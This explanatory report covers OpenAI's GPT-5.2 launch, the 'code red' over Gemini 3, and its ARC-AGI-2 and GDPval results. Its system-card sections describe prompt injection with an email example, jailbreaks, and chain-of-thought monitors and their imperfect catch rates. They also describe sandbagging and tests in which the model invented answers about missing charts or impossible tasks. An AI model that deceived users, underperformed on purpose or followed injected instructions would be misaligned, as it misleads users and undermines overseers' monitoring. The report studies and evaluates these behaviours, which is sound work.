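# GPT-5.2: OpenAI's December 2025 model and the "code red" over Gemini 3

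## What was the "code red", and did it produce GPT-5.2?

On 1 December 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "code red", an internal order to put other projects aside and improve ChatGPT while Google was gaining ground. The chatbot, launched in November 2022, had more than 800 million weekly users by late 2025. On 11 December, OpenAI released GPT-5.2, a family of large language models that most people encountered through ChatGPT. Press accounts often treated the model as the result of the order, but OpenAI's executives said it was not.

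### Why Gemini 3 worried OpenAI

Google launched Gemini 3, its latest model, on 18 November, according to Business Chief's *Why Has Sam Altman Declared Code Red Over Google’s Gemini 3?* It added the model to much of its product range, including Search, on the first day, according to *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025). Gemini 3 also did very well on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, and topped several public rankings. Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, posted that after three years of daily ChatGPT use and two hours with Gemini 3 he was "not going back", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Hits the Panic Button as Sam Altman Declares ‘Code Red’*. Altman publicly called it a "great model".

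The user numbers were less dramatic than that. Google reported 650 million monthly users for its Gemini app in October, up from 450 million in July. All of that growth came before Gemini 3, and eWeek dated the surge from August, when Google released an image generator called Nano Banana. ChatGPT's 800 million users were a weekly count, which leaves out many people who visit only once a month, so its lead over Gemini was bigger than the two figures suggest. *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) gave preliminary web traffic figures for November of 5.8 billion visits for ChatGPT and 1.35 billion for Gemini. But Gemini's visits had risen 14.3% in a month, while ChatGPT's had fallen for the second time that year.

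A slowdown was dangerous for OpenAI even with a lead of that size. The company was losing money and hoped to raise another $100 billion, so it had to show investors that ChatGPT would keep growing. It had also signed deals worth $1.4 trillion, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Keegan in *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini*.

Gemini 3 also raised a technical worry about pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, in which it learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Google credited part of Gemini 3's gains to this stage, which many in the industry had thought nearly exhausted as a source of progress. Kahn and colleagues reported rumours that many of OpenAI's own large pretraining runs in 2025 had failed to beat earlier models. Altman conceded something close to this the following summer, when he told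 TIME that on pretraining "we fell behind where we wanted to be", a remark that appears in eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026).

Google had declared its own "code red" in December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT's release, when Google's managers feared for the future of Search.

### The memo of 1 December

Altman gave the order in an internal memo, which outsiders know about only through reporters. The Information and The Wall Street Journal saw the text. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) confirmed the memo through its own unnamed sources, one of whom said Altman had called for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT.

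Altman wanted the chatbot to be faster and more reliable, adapt better to each user, and answer a wider range of questions, according to the Journal passage reproduced in Thurrott's *OpenAI Declares ‘Code Red’ Alert*. The Information reported a longer list, according to Sun (2025) in *OpenAI Reportedly Accelerates GPT-5.2 Release Following CEO's 'Code Red' Alert*. It included better image generation, a higher place on LMArena (a public ranking based on people's votes between models' answers) and fewer "overrefusals", where the chatbot turns down a harmless request.

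In a more contentious instruction, Altman asked for "better use of user signals", according to *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025). These signals include users' one-click ratings of answers, as opposed to assessments by professionals. An earlier shift towards such ratings had helped make OpenAI's GPT-4o model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and critics have accused that model of worsening some users' severe mental-health problems. The same article reported that Altman believed the company had dealt with the worst of this and could now benefit from people using the product more.

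To free up staff, OpenAI postponed its advertising plans, shopping and health agents (AI programs that carry out tasks for users), and Pulse, which writes a personal morning briefing. It also planned to pause work on its video generator, Sora, for eight weeks. Managers temporarily moved people between teams and held daily calls, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’*.

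Altman also told staff in the memo that OpenAI would release a new reasoning model the following week, and that the model was ahead of Gemini 3 in the company's internal tests.

### What OpenAI released on 11 December

A reasoning model works through a problem in intermediate steps before answering, which takes more time and computation but tends to improve results on hard questions. GPT-5.2 came in three versions that differ largely in how much they reason. GPT-5.2 Instant answers quickly, GPT-5.2 Thinking reasons first, and GPT-5.2 Pro uses the most computation. Developers using OpenAI's programming interface (API) can also adjust the amount of reasoning with a setting called reasoning effort. *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), OpenAI's launch announcement, describes a new top level of this setting, xhigh, for Thinking and Pro.

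On launch day, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reported in *GPT-5.2* that the model could take in 400,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once and write up to 128,000, limits unchanged since GPT-5. The Instant model in the API had a smaller window of 128,000 tokens. The knowledge cutoff, the date after which a model has seen no training text, moved from 30 September 2024 for GPT-5.1 to 31 August 2025 for GPT-5.2.

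Prices went up, which Willison called rare. In dollars per million tokens, OpenAI charged developers:

| Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1.25 | 10 |
| GPT-5.2 (Instant and Thinking) | 1.75 | 14 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 15 | 120 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 21 | 168 |

That is 1.4 times the old price in every row. OpenAI argued that the new model cost less to run on several of the company's own tests because it needed fewer tokens to reach a given quality. ChatGPT subscription prices stayed the same.

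OpenAI disclosed very little about how it had made the model. The announcement named the hardware, Nvidia chips in Microsoft's data centres. According to Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, Aidan Clark, the vice president in charge of training research, told reporters that OpenAI had made improvements across the board, including in pretraining, but declined to describe the methods. OpenAI did publish a system card, a document reporting the model's safety tests at release.

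### Did the memo create the model, move its date or speed it along?

The memo did not create GPT-5.2. Ten days is far too short to build such a model, and Altman was already promising one in the memo itself. The later knowledge cutoff also suggests earlier work, since OpenAI had trained on newer text than it used for GPT-5.1. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, told reporters that the company had been building the model "for many months". Simo had an obvious interest in saying so, but other executives said that early customers, including the legal software company Harvey and the note-taking app Notion, had been testing GPT-5.2 for "several weeks", a claim that outsiders could contradict if it were false. A working version therefore existed in November. Kahn concluded that OpenAI must have finished the model before the code red, which goes slightly too far because companies often keep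 adjusting a model while testers use it.

GPT-5.2 was also a poor match for what Altman had asked for. The memo was about the everyday experience of ChatGPT, whereas OpenAI sold GPT-5.2 as a model for professional work, good at spreadsheets, presentations and code. In the launch announcement, OpenAI said it was still working on overrefusals, one of the memo's reported targets. The new image generator that OpenAI released on 16 December looks much more like a response to the memo.

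It is harder to tell whether the code red changed the release date. On 5 December Tom Warren of The Verge, citing unnamed sources, reported that GPT-5.2 was "ready to be released" and that OpenAI planned to release it on 9 December as its first response to Gemini 3. Hall quotes the passage in *Next ChatGPT upgrade imminent following ‘code red’ declaration*. Sun's account of the same report adds that OpenAI had originally meant to release the model later in December. If so, the date moved by at most about three weeks. The gap between releases did shrink, from 97 days between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 to 29 days between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

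Simo said the code red had helped with the release, "but that's not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". This need not contradict The Verge's report. Altman was telling staff on 1 December that the model would come out the next week, so OpenAI had probably made any decision to bring it forward by the time he sent the memo. In that case, Gemini 3 would have prompted both the early date and the code red, and Simo's statement would be true as worded. Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* reported that executives also said it was incorrect to see GPT-5.2 as a response to Gemini 3 at all. That is harder to believe, because The Verge's sources described it as one and Altman had presented the model to staff by comparing it with Gemini 3.

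Simo told Axios that OpenAI had not rushed out a model that needed more work. The main evidence against this is a report, apparently from The Wall Street Journal, that some employees had wanted to wait. Most accounts of the report are second-hand, and some make stronger claims than others. Garner (2025), in *When Speed Beats Perfection*, wrote that staff had reportedly argued for more time and "were overruled", while IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman's OpenAI Rushes GPT-5.2 to Market After 'Code Red'* said only that some workers apparently wished to postpone the release to develop the model further. Neither account specifies how many people objected or whether they had a particular fault in mind. Some engineers would like another month before almost any launch, so the report is weak evidence of a bad decision, but better evidence that OpenAI chose the date partly for reasons other than the state of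 the model.

Sources differ on whether GPT-5.2 was the model code-named Garlic. The Information reported on 2 December that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had told colleagues about Garlic the week before and described it as promising. By Sun's summary, Garlic still needed post-training (the later stage that shapes how a model behaves) and safety evaluations, and Chen hoped to release a version by early 2026, perhaps as GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5. Sun treated Garlic and the imminent GPT-5.2 as separate models. Kahn and colleagues said they were the same, and the day before the launch Altman posted a video of himself cooking with a lot of garlic. If Garlic was GPT-5.2 and Chen's description was accurate, OpenAI finished the training and safety tests in about two weeks, which could fairly be called rushed. That timeline would also be hard to reconcile with customers having used the model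 for several weeks. At least one of these accounts is wrong or incomplete, and outsiders had little to check them against because OpenAI would not discuss the training.

The only undisputed part is that the code red added resources. Simo said that more of the company's resources had gone to ChatGPT in general and that this had helped the launch. She did not say how much it had helped, but customers already had a model, and there were only ten days in which the extra resources could make a difference.

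### How the code red ended

OpenAI's executives soon described the code red as routine. Fortune (2025) reported that Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, called it "a way of forcing company focus" at an event on 9 December. Chen said in an interview for Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) that the company had declared code reds several times before. One came in early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong and cheap model. Altman expected to declare one "once maybe twice a year for a long time", according to Okemwa in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI has declared 'code red' multiple times this year*. All three men had reason to sound calm, but the earlier code reds make it less likely that this one was a sign of panic.

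On launch day, Altman told CNBC that Gemini 3 "has had less of an impact on our metrics than we feared", according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI launches GPT‑5.2 AI model after ‘code red’ to counter Google competition*. He expected the code red to end by January. Kahn and colleagues described an eight-week plan ending in late January with a second big product update.

The code red seems to have ended roughly on time, without a public announcement. On 6 February 2026 Altman wrote to staff that ChatGPT was again growing by more than 10% a month and that an updated chat model was due within days. Reuters' *OpenAI CEO says ChatGPT back to over 10% monthly growth, CNBC reports* (2026) still gave the number of weekly users as "more than 800 million", the same round figure as in December, so the evidence for the recovery is Altman's own statement. If that chat model was the promised second update,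 it came a little late. Business Today (2026) reported that OpenAI had by then begun testing advertisements in ChatGPT, so at least one of the postponed projects had resumed.

Some other effects lasted longer. The Financial Times, drawing on ten current and former employees, reported that senior staff had left as OpenAI moved resources from long-term research to ChatGPT (relayed in Gülen, 2026, *“Code Red” memo triggers strategic reorganization at OpenAI*). One was Jerry Tworek, who had led the development of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. He wanted to try research that he found "hard to do at OpenAI". Altman had also paused Sora for eight weeks, and by August 2026 OpenAI was winding it down.

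## What do the gains on ARC-AGI-2 and GDPval show?

In the table at the top of OpenAI's launch announcement, GPT-5.2 Thinking improved most on ARC-AGI-2 and GDPval. The score rose from 17.6% to 52.9% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract grid puzzles run by an outside foundation, and from 38.8% to 70.9% on GDPval, OpenAI's own test of office work. The ARC-AGI-2 result is easier to trust because OpenAI neither wrote the puzzles nor marked the answers. The GDPval result is closer to what people pay for, but it needs more explanation.

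### How ARC-AGI-2 works

François Chollet, an AI researcher, published the first version of the puzzles in 2019 to test how well a system learns something new, as opposed to how much it already knows. ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet co-founded, released the harder ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. Each puzzle has a few pairs of grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. A very easy invented example would be:

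```
             Input      Output
Example 1    0 0 0      0 4 0
             0 4 0      0 4 0
             0 0 0      0 4 0

Example 2    7 0 0      7 0 0
             0 0 0      7 0 0
             0 0 0      7 0 0

Test         0 0 0        ?
             0 0 0
             0 0 2
```

The coloured cell fills its column, so the answer has 2s all the way down the right-hand side. Each number stands for a colour, and people see the colours while language models receive the numbers. Real puzzles have much harder rules and grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. The solver gets two attempts at each test grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorising the solution to one should not help with the next.

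Official scores are based on hidden puzzles. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) describe two hidden sets of 120 puzzles each in *ARC Prize 2025*. The private set is for competition entries, which run offline. Testing a commercial model means sending the puzzles to the company's servers, so ARC Prize uses a separate "semi-private" set for those tests and accepts some risk of leaks.

GPT-5.2 still scored a little below a typical person on ARC-AGI-2. The average test-taker got 60%, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*. The 100% often given as the human score is a group result, meaning that at least two members of the public solved each puzzle.

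### GPT-5.2's scores and their cost

ARC Prize publishes the cost per puzzle next to each score, since a developer can often buy a better score by letting a system reason for longer or try many times. These were the main results around the time of the launch:

| System | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 17.6% | $1.17 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.1% | $0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
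| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 45.1% | – |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 52.9% | $1.90 |
| Poetiq's system | 54% | about $30 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | $15.72 |

Claude Opus 4.5 was the latest large model from Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. Deep Think is the slower, more thorough mode of Gemini 3. The costs for GPT-5.2 come from *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3*, and those for Claude, Gemini 3 Pro and Poetiq from ARC Prize (2025).

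On a set of 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, GPT-5.1 Thinking solved about 21 and GPT-5.2 Thinking about 63, a difference too large to be due to chance. GPT-5.2 Pro cost eight times as much as GPT-5.2 Thinking, but their scores differed by only one or two puzzles, which could easily be due to chance.

*Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) puts GPT-5.1's cost at $1.17 per puzzle. *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3* puts it at $17.6 and concludes that GPT-5.2 Thinking tripled the score at a lower cost, but 17.6 is also GPT-5.1's percentage score, so this looks like a copying error. The $1.17 figure is also much more plausible given GPT-5.1's prices. If it is right, GPT-5.2 Thinking cost about 60% more per puzzle than GPT-5.1, mostly because OpenAI's price per token was 1.4 times as high. Adjusted for price, GPT-5.2 used only about 16% more tokens while solving three times as many puzzles.

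Poetiq builds software around other companies' models. Its system, built on Gemini 3 Pro, uses what ARC Prize calls a refinement loop: the model proposes a solution, the software checks it against the example pairs, and the model tries again with that feedback. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% but multiplied the cost by nearly 40. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* reported that both versions of GPT-5.2 still trailed Poetiq. Going by the score ARC Prize had verified, however, Pro was level with it. GPT-5.2 Thinking came within a point or so of Poetiq at about a sixteenth of the cost, without any special software around it. Poetiq soon reported 75% with GPT-5.2 inside its system, at under $8 a puzzle, although that was on the public puzzles, where scores tend to be higher.

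### Was it really 390 times cheaper?

OpenAI also announced that GPT-5.2 Pro had matched an earlier result on ARC-AGI-1, the original and easier set of puzzles, at roughly one 390th of the cost. In December 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 model had scored 88% at an estimated $4,500 a puzzle. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at $11.64 a puzzle, according to the ARC Prize post that Willison quoted.

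The ratio of 390 is calculated correctly, but it depends on an uncertain estimate that o3 cost $4,500 a puzzle. OpenAI never sold that version of o3, and other estimates conflict with this one. The o3 preview ran in two configurations. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, the larger one used 172 times as much computation as the smaller and scored only about 12 points higher. The *Addendum* puts the smaller configuration at $200 a puzzle. At that rate the larger one would have cost about $34,000, whereas $4,500 implies only $26 for the smaller one. The true ratio could therefore be several times higher than 390.

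The bigger problem is that the 390-fold saving is measured from the o3 preview, an unusually expensive first attempt at these puzzles. Much of the saving since then came from running far fewer attempts in parallel on each puzzle, and most of it came before GPT-5.2. Gemini 3 Deep Think had already scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at an estimated $44 a puzzle, about a hundredth of the o3 preview's cost. GPT-5.2 Pro then cut that cost by a factor of about four, with a slightly better score. That is a large saving for a few weeks, but the 390-fold figure covers a year of progress across the industry.

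### Had the models learned the format?

On 5 December 2025, six days before GPT-5.2's launch, ARC Prize warned that newer models were probably "overfitting" to its puzzles, meaning they had become good at this kind of test in a way that might not carry over to other problems.

The evidence came from Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC Prize's instructions to the model didn't mention ARC or colours, and the grids were only numbers. Yet the model's reasoning contained "Target is Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which match ARC's standard colours for those numbers. Its training data must have included a lot of ARC material for it to recognise the format from digits alone. ARC Prize couldn't tell whether Google had trained it on this material deliberately, or how much it had helped.

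Even if the hidden puzzles never leaked, they resemble the public ones closely enough that a model trained on many public puzzles has an advantage. Chollet and colleagues repeated the warning in January 2026, again citing only the evidence from Gemini.

ARC Prize had not shown the same thing for GPT-5.2, but there are reasons to suspect it. OpenAI had trained the o3 preview on ARC's public training puzzles a year earlier. GPT-5.1's knowledge cutoff fell six months before ARC-AGI-2 came out, while GPT-5.2's fell five months after, so the newer model's training data could have included public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, along with people's solutions and discussions. This may explain some of the jump from GPT-5.1's 17.6% to GPT-5.2's 52.9%, though a cutoff date doesn't indicate which puzzles a company might use in later stages of training. Comparing GPT-5.2 with Gemini 3 is probably fairer than comparing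 it with GPT-5.1, since Gemini 3 had clearly learned the format as well.

Later models give some idea of how far this skill carried over. In March 2026, ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, which puts a model in small games with no instructions, so it has to work out the goal by playing. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. Overfitting is not the only possible explanation, because the new test also demands planning and memory, but a high score on ARC-AGI-2 was clearly a poor guide to performance on ARC-AGI-3. By September, though, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard setup and 99.9% in one that let it keep its earlier reasoning between moves, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

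ARC-AGI-2 is nearly solved. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 scored 95.8%, Gemini 4 Carbon 94.2% and Claude Fable 5.2 93.8%. Inkling 2 Mini, a small model from Thinking Machines, scored 49.3%, not far below GPT-5.2 Thinking's record from a year earlier. In the offline competition, where entrants can't use the big commercial models, the winning score is 91.25%, up from 24% in 2025 (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). ARC Prize plans to release a fourth version of the benchmark in early 2027.

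### How GDPval works

GDPval is a more practical test. It measures whether a professional would prefer a model's work or that of another, experienced professional on the same task. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, describes how the company built the test. OpenAI took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and, within each sector, picked the occupations with the largest total pay among those done mostly on a computer. The resulting 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

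OpenAI then hired people from these occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, to write tasks based on work they had done. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a legal document. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours. The full set has 1,320 tasks, and the published results use a subset of 220, or five per occupation.

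OpenAI grades a model by showing another expert in the same occupation the request, the files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one of them by a human. The grader ranks them and explains why, which takes over an hour on average. In the original study, researchers collected nine such comparisons per task for each model. Blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, and Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes named itself. Graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time, which isn't surprising for work of this kind, but it means many individual verdicts are close calls.

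OpenAI designed GDPval, paid the graders and reported the results, so some suspicion is natural. In the test's favour, the original paper ranked a rival model, Claude Opus 4.1, first. It won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons, ahead of GPT-5.

### Splitting the 70.9%

OpenAI's announcement described GPT-5.2 Thinking as its first model to perform "at or above a human expert level". The 70.9% behind this counts ties as successes. An appendix to the announcement splits the figure:

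| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear wins | 35.5% | 49.8% | 60.0% |
| Ties | 3.3% | 21.1% | 14.1% |
| Wins or ties | 38.8% | 70.9% | 74.1% |
| "No ties" score | 37.1% | 61.0% | 67.6% |

The headline GDPval score rose by 32.1 points, with 14.3 from clear wins and 17.8 from ties. More than half of the improvement was therefore in work that graders judged only as good as the professional's. A tie with an experienced professional is still a good result, and GPT-5.2 Thinking lost 29% of its comparisons, compared with 61% for GPT-5. But the headline figure of 71%, which includes ties, gives a more favorable impression than the win rate alone, which is about half.

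Ties became six times as common, which is odd. Closer contests should produce some increase, but the graders might also have called ties more readily than before. If so, part of the headline gain would come from a change in grading. OpenAI's announcement doesn't explain the increase.

The "no ties" score avoids most of this problem. OpenAI doesn't define it there, but the numbers are close to those you get by counting each tie as half a win. On this measure GPT-5.2 Thinking improved by 24 points, from 37.1% to 61.0%. That is probably the best single summary of the gain, and the model still comes out ahead of the professionals on these tasks.

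The choice of baseline also makes GPT-5.2's GDPval gain look larger. Most rows in OpenAI's table compare the model with its immediate predecessor, GPT-5.1, but the GDPval row compares it with GPT-5, which was four months old. The 24-point gain therefore didn't all come from one release. OpenAI did compare GPT-5.2 directly with GPT-5.1 on a narrower kind of office work, an internal test of spreadsheet tasks for junior investment bankers, where the score rose 9 points, from 59.1% to 68.4%. The two tests are too different for their gains to be compared directly.

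OpenAI noted that GPT-5.2 Thinking has tools in ChatGPT that GPT-5 lacked, and the announcement emphasized its new spreadsheet and presentation features. This could matter a great deal on GDPval, where GPT-5 had lost mainly because of formatting. Over half of the PDFs it produced contained stray black squares. Patwardhan and colleagues got rid of the squares by telling GPT-5 to check its files carefully, and the full prompt, which included other instructions, raised its win rate by 5 points. Customers benefit whether a better slide deck comes from a more intelligent model or from better software, but the GDPval score mixes the two, so it doesn't show on its own how quickly models are becoming more intelligent.

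OpenAI ran the test at the highest reasoning effort available in ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive plan for individuals, so people on cheaper plans would often have received weaker work.

### Would GPT-5.2 save a professional time?

OpenAI claimed in its announcement that GPT-5.2 did these tasks more than 11 times as fast as experts, at less than 1% of the cost. Those figures cover only the time and cost of generating the answer. Someone still has to check the work, and redo it if it isn't good enough.

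Patwardhan and colleagues had already worked out a simple way to include this. If an expert tries the model once and does the task personally whenever the result falls short, then

expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − *w*) × expert's time

where *w* is the share of tasks on which the model's work is good enough. In their data the expert's time averaged 404 minutes and review took 109. For GPT-5, *w* was 39% and the model needed about 4 or 5 minutes, so the expected time was 360 minutes, a saving of 11%.

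The same formula gives a rough estimate for GPT-5.2 Thinking. At 11 times an expert's speed, it takes about 37 minutes, much longer than GPT-5. If the expert accepts both wins and ties, *w* is 70.9% and the expected time falls to 263 minutes, a saving of 35%. If the expert accepts only clear wins, the expected time is 349 minutes, a saving of 14%. The first assumption seems more sensible, since there is little reason to redo work that is as good as your own. So the practical gain was perhaps a third of the expert's time, which is about three times the saving from GPT-5 but much less than "11 times as fast" suggests.

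This estimate could be too low. When other experts reviewed the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they most often judged its work acceptable but not as good as the human's, and many people would happily use work like that. The estimate could also be too high, because it ignores the harm from serious mistakes. The same experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud, and one such failure could outweigh the savings from many good spreadsheets.

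The other big limitation is that GDPval uses tasks OpenAI calls "well-specified". Each request contains everything the model needs, and the model answers once, without asking questions or getting feedback. The test leaves out work that depends on unwritten knowledge, proprietary software or talking to colleagues. In real jobs, finding out what the client wants and where the right data is can be most of the work. Patwardhan and colleagues tested the effect of missing context by cutting the requests to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find particular data. GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out that context. The models in the original study also won less often on tasks that took people longer. The GPT-5.2 announcement has no results for shortened requests, so its GDPval score doesn't show whether GPT-5.2 is better at working out missing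 context.

GPT-5.2's result therefore supports the claim that, given a clear brief for a self-contained piece of computer work, the model could often produce something that a professional in the field would rate as highly as a colleague's work. That was new for an OpenAI model and commercially important. The result does not show that the model could do the jobs of the people who wrote the tasks.

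GDPval has been less prominent in OpenAI's recent results. The company reported no GDPval score for GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes (2026), so that model can't be compared directly with GPT-5.2 on the test OpenAI put first in December 2025.

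## What did the system card find and conclude?

The main source on GPT-5.2's safety is OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), released on launch day. OpenAI treated the model as another member of the GPT-5 family, with largely the same safeguards, so the card mostly reports what changed from GPT-5.1. It covers the Instant and Thinking versions but has no separate results for Pro.

In the system card, GPT-5.2 Thinking improved on most measures of how it handles harmful and sensitive requests, while GPT-5.2 Instant got worse about as often as it got better. Thinking also became much more likely to make up answers in some of OpenAI's deception tests. These results only partly support what Fidji Simo told reporters at the launch, according to Kahn, which was that OpenAI was "improving on pretty much every dimension of safety".

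### Harmful and sensitive requests

OpenAI tested both versions on difficult conversations, based on cases that its earlier models had handled badly. A score of 0.9 means that nine in ten responses complied with the company's policies. OpenAI warned that failure rates on these conversations do not represent ordinary use. These are some of the results, along with those of a separate test of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals:

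| Test | Thinking, 5.1 | Thinking, 5.2 | Instant, 5.1 | Instant, 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.684 | 0.915 | 0.883 | 0.995 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.785 | 0.955 | 0.945 | 0.938 |
| Self-harm | 0.937 | 0.963 | 0.925 | 0.938 |
| Harassment | 0.749 | 0.859 | 0.836 | 0.770 |
| Hate | 0.824 | 0.923 | 0.897 | 0.802 |
| Jailbreaks | 0.959 | 0.975 | 0.976 | 0.878 |

GPT-5.2 Thinking improved in ten of the 11 content categories and kept a perfect score in the other, extremism. Its biggest gains were in mental health, where the share of unacceptable responses fell from 31.6% to 8.5%, and emotional reliance (unhealthy dependence on the chatbot), where it fell from 21.5% to 4.5%. These were pressing problems for OpenAI, which faced several lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' suicides and another, filed on launch day, alleging that it had contributed to a murder-suicide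 in Connecticut.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives newer scores for the older models, and GPT-5.2 Thinking again matched or beat GPT-5.1 Thinking in every category listed. The list no longer included mental health or emotional reliance. OpenAI had started testing those with simulated users and long conversations because some problems emerge only over many exchanges, as its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) explains. The December tests graded a single reply in a fixed conversation, so they gave little evidence about what might happen to a distressed person who talked to ChatGPT for hours.

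Instant improved in five categories, got worse in five and stayed the same in one. Its failure rate on hate nearly doubled, from 10.3% to 19.8%. OpenAI described both versions as generally "on par with or better than" their predecessors, which is generous to Instant. Some of the smaller changes may be noise, and OpenAI did not give the number of conversations in each category.

Instant's failure rate on jailbreaks rose from 2.4% to 12.2%. OpenAI attributed part of the increase to errors by the automated grader and the rest to a real decline on requests for help with illicit activity, which it promised to investigate. Thinking became slightly more resistant to jailbreaks. It also did much better than GPT-5.1 Thinking on a harder test that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5.4.

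Instant also refused fewer requests for sexual text. OpenAI said this did not affect content involving minors, although Instant's score in that category fell from 0.957 to 0.935. The company said its existing protections worked for users it knew to be under 18, and it added safeguards in ChatGPT for everyone else. Teenagers who had not given their age were harder to protect, since OpenAI was only starting to roll out a system for predicting users' ages.

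The largest improvement was against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads while doing a task. For example, an email might contain an instruction to forward the user's other messages. On a test with simulated email, Instant's score rose from 0.575 to 0.997 and Thinking's from 0.811 to 0.978. However, the test examples came from the same data that OpenAI had used for training. The scores show that the models had learned to resist known attacks, but OpenAI cautioned that they overstate resistance to new ones.

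In December, GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 63.3% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations, compared with 64.0% for GPT-5.1. OpenAI later adjusted the scores because the test can reward long answers, and GPT-5.1's were about 60% longer. After the adjustment, OpenAI put GPT-5.2 ahead by 56.8% to 50.9%.

### How often did GPT-5.2 deceive real users?

OpenAI counts a response as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions, even without any intent to mislead. Examples include inventing a citation, misreporting what a tool returned, and falsely claiming to be working in the background.

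This is often impossible to spot from the answer alone, so OpenAI uses a second AI model as a monitor to read the first model's written reasoning, called its chain of thought. For example, if a search fails and the model notes the failure in its reasoning but tells the user it found three relevant articles, a monitor that reads both texts can catch the mismatch. Before launch, OpenAI tried GPT-5.2 Thinking on some real ChatGPT traffic and ran monitors over large samples of it. They flagged 1.6% of responses, down from 7.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking.

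The fall is large partly because GPT-5.1's rate was unusually high. The GPT-5 system card reported a rate of about 2.1% for GPT-5 and 4.8% for OpenAI's older o3. Most of the improvement in GPT-5.2 therefore reversed a deterioration between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1.

The monitor also makes mistakes. When OpenAI checked it for the GPT-5 card, it caught 84% of the deceptive conversations in an internal dataset, and 81% of the conversations it flagged were deceptive. It may have caught a smaller share of GPT-5.2's deceptive conversations. In April 2026, OpenAI added a section to the GPT-5.2 card reporting that the model's reasoning was somewhat less informative to a monitor than GPT-5's. The clearest problem was with sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. In some cases, GPT-5.2 wrote in its chain of thought that it should not use a hint, yet still became more likely to choose a wrong answer.

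This matters for the comparison with GPT-5 because the gap is small. A drop in the monitor's catch rate from 84% to 64% would be enough to explain the fall from GPT-5's 2.1% to GPT-5.2's 1.6%. To explain the fall from GPT-5.1's 7.7%, the catch rate would have had to drop to about 17%, which is hard to believe. So GPT-5.2 very probably deceived users less than GPT-5.1 did, but it may have been no better than GPT-5.

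Later models don't have directly comparable figures. From GPT-5.4 onwards, OpenAI estimated deception before release by having the new model rewrite the last reply in past conversations. It acknowledged that this method can be significantly biased.

### Why did it describe images that weren't there?

OpenAI also put Thinking in situations where it could not do what the user asked and should have admitted it. Here the results were much worse:

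| Test | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts like those that had led to deception before | 11.8% | 5.4% |
| Missing image, strict output rules | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Missing image, lenient output rules | 34.1% | 54.0% |
| Broken browsing tool | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Impossible coding tasks | 17.6% | 25.6% |

The missing-image test asks the model about charts in scientific papers but leaves out the charts. An invented example is "How many of the lines in this chart rise after 2010? Only output an integer." Saying that there is no chart would be honest but would break the format instruction. If the model answers "3", it follows the instruction but makes up a result, which OpenAI counts as deception.

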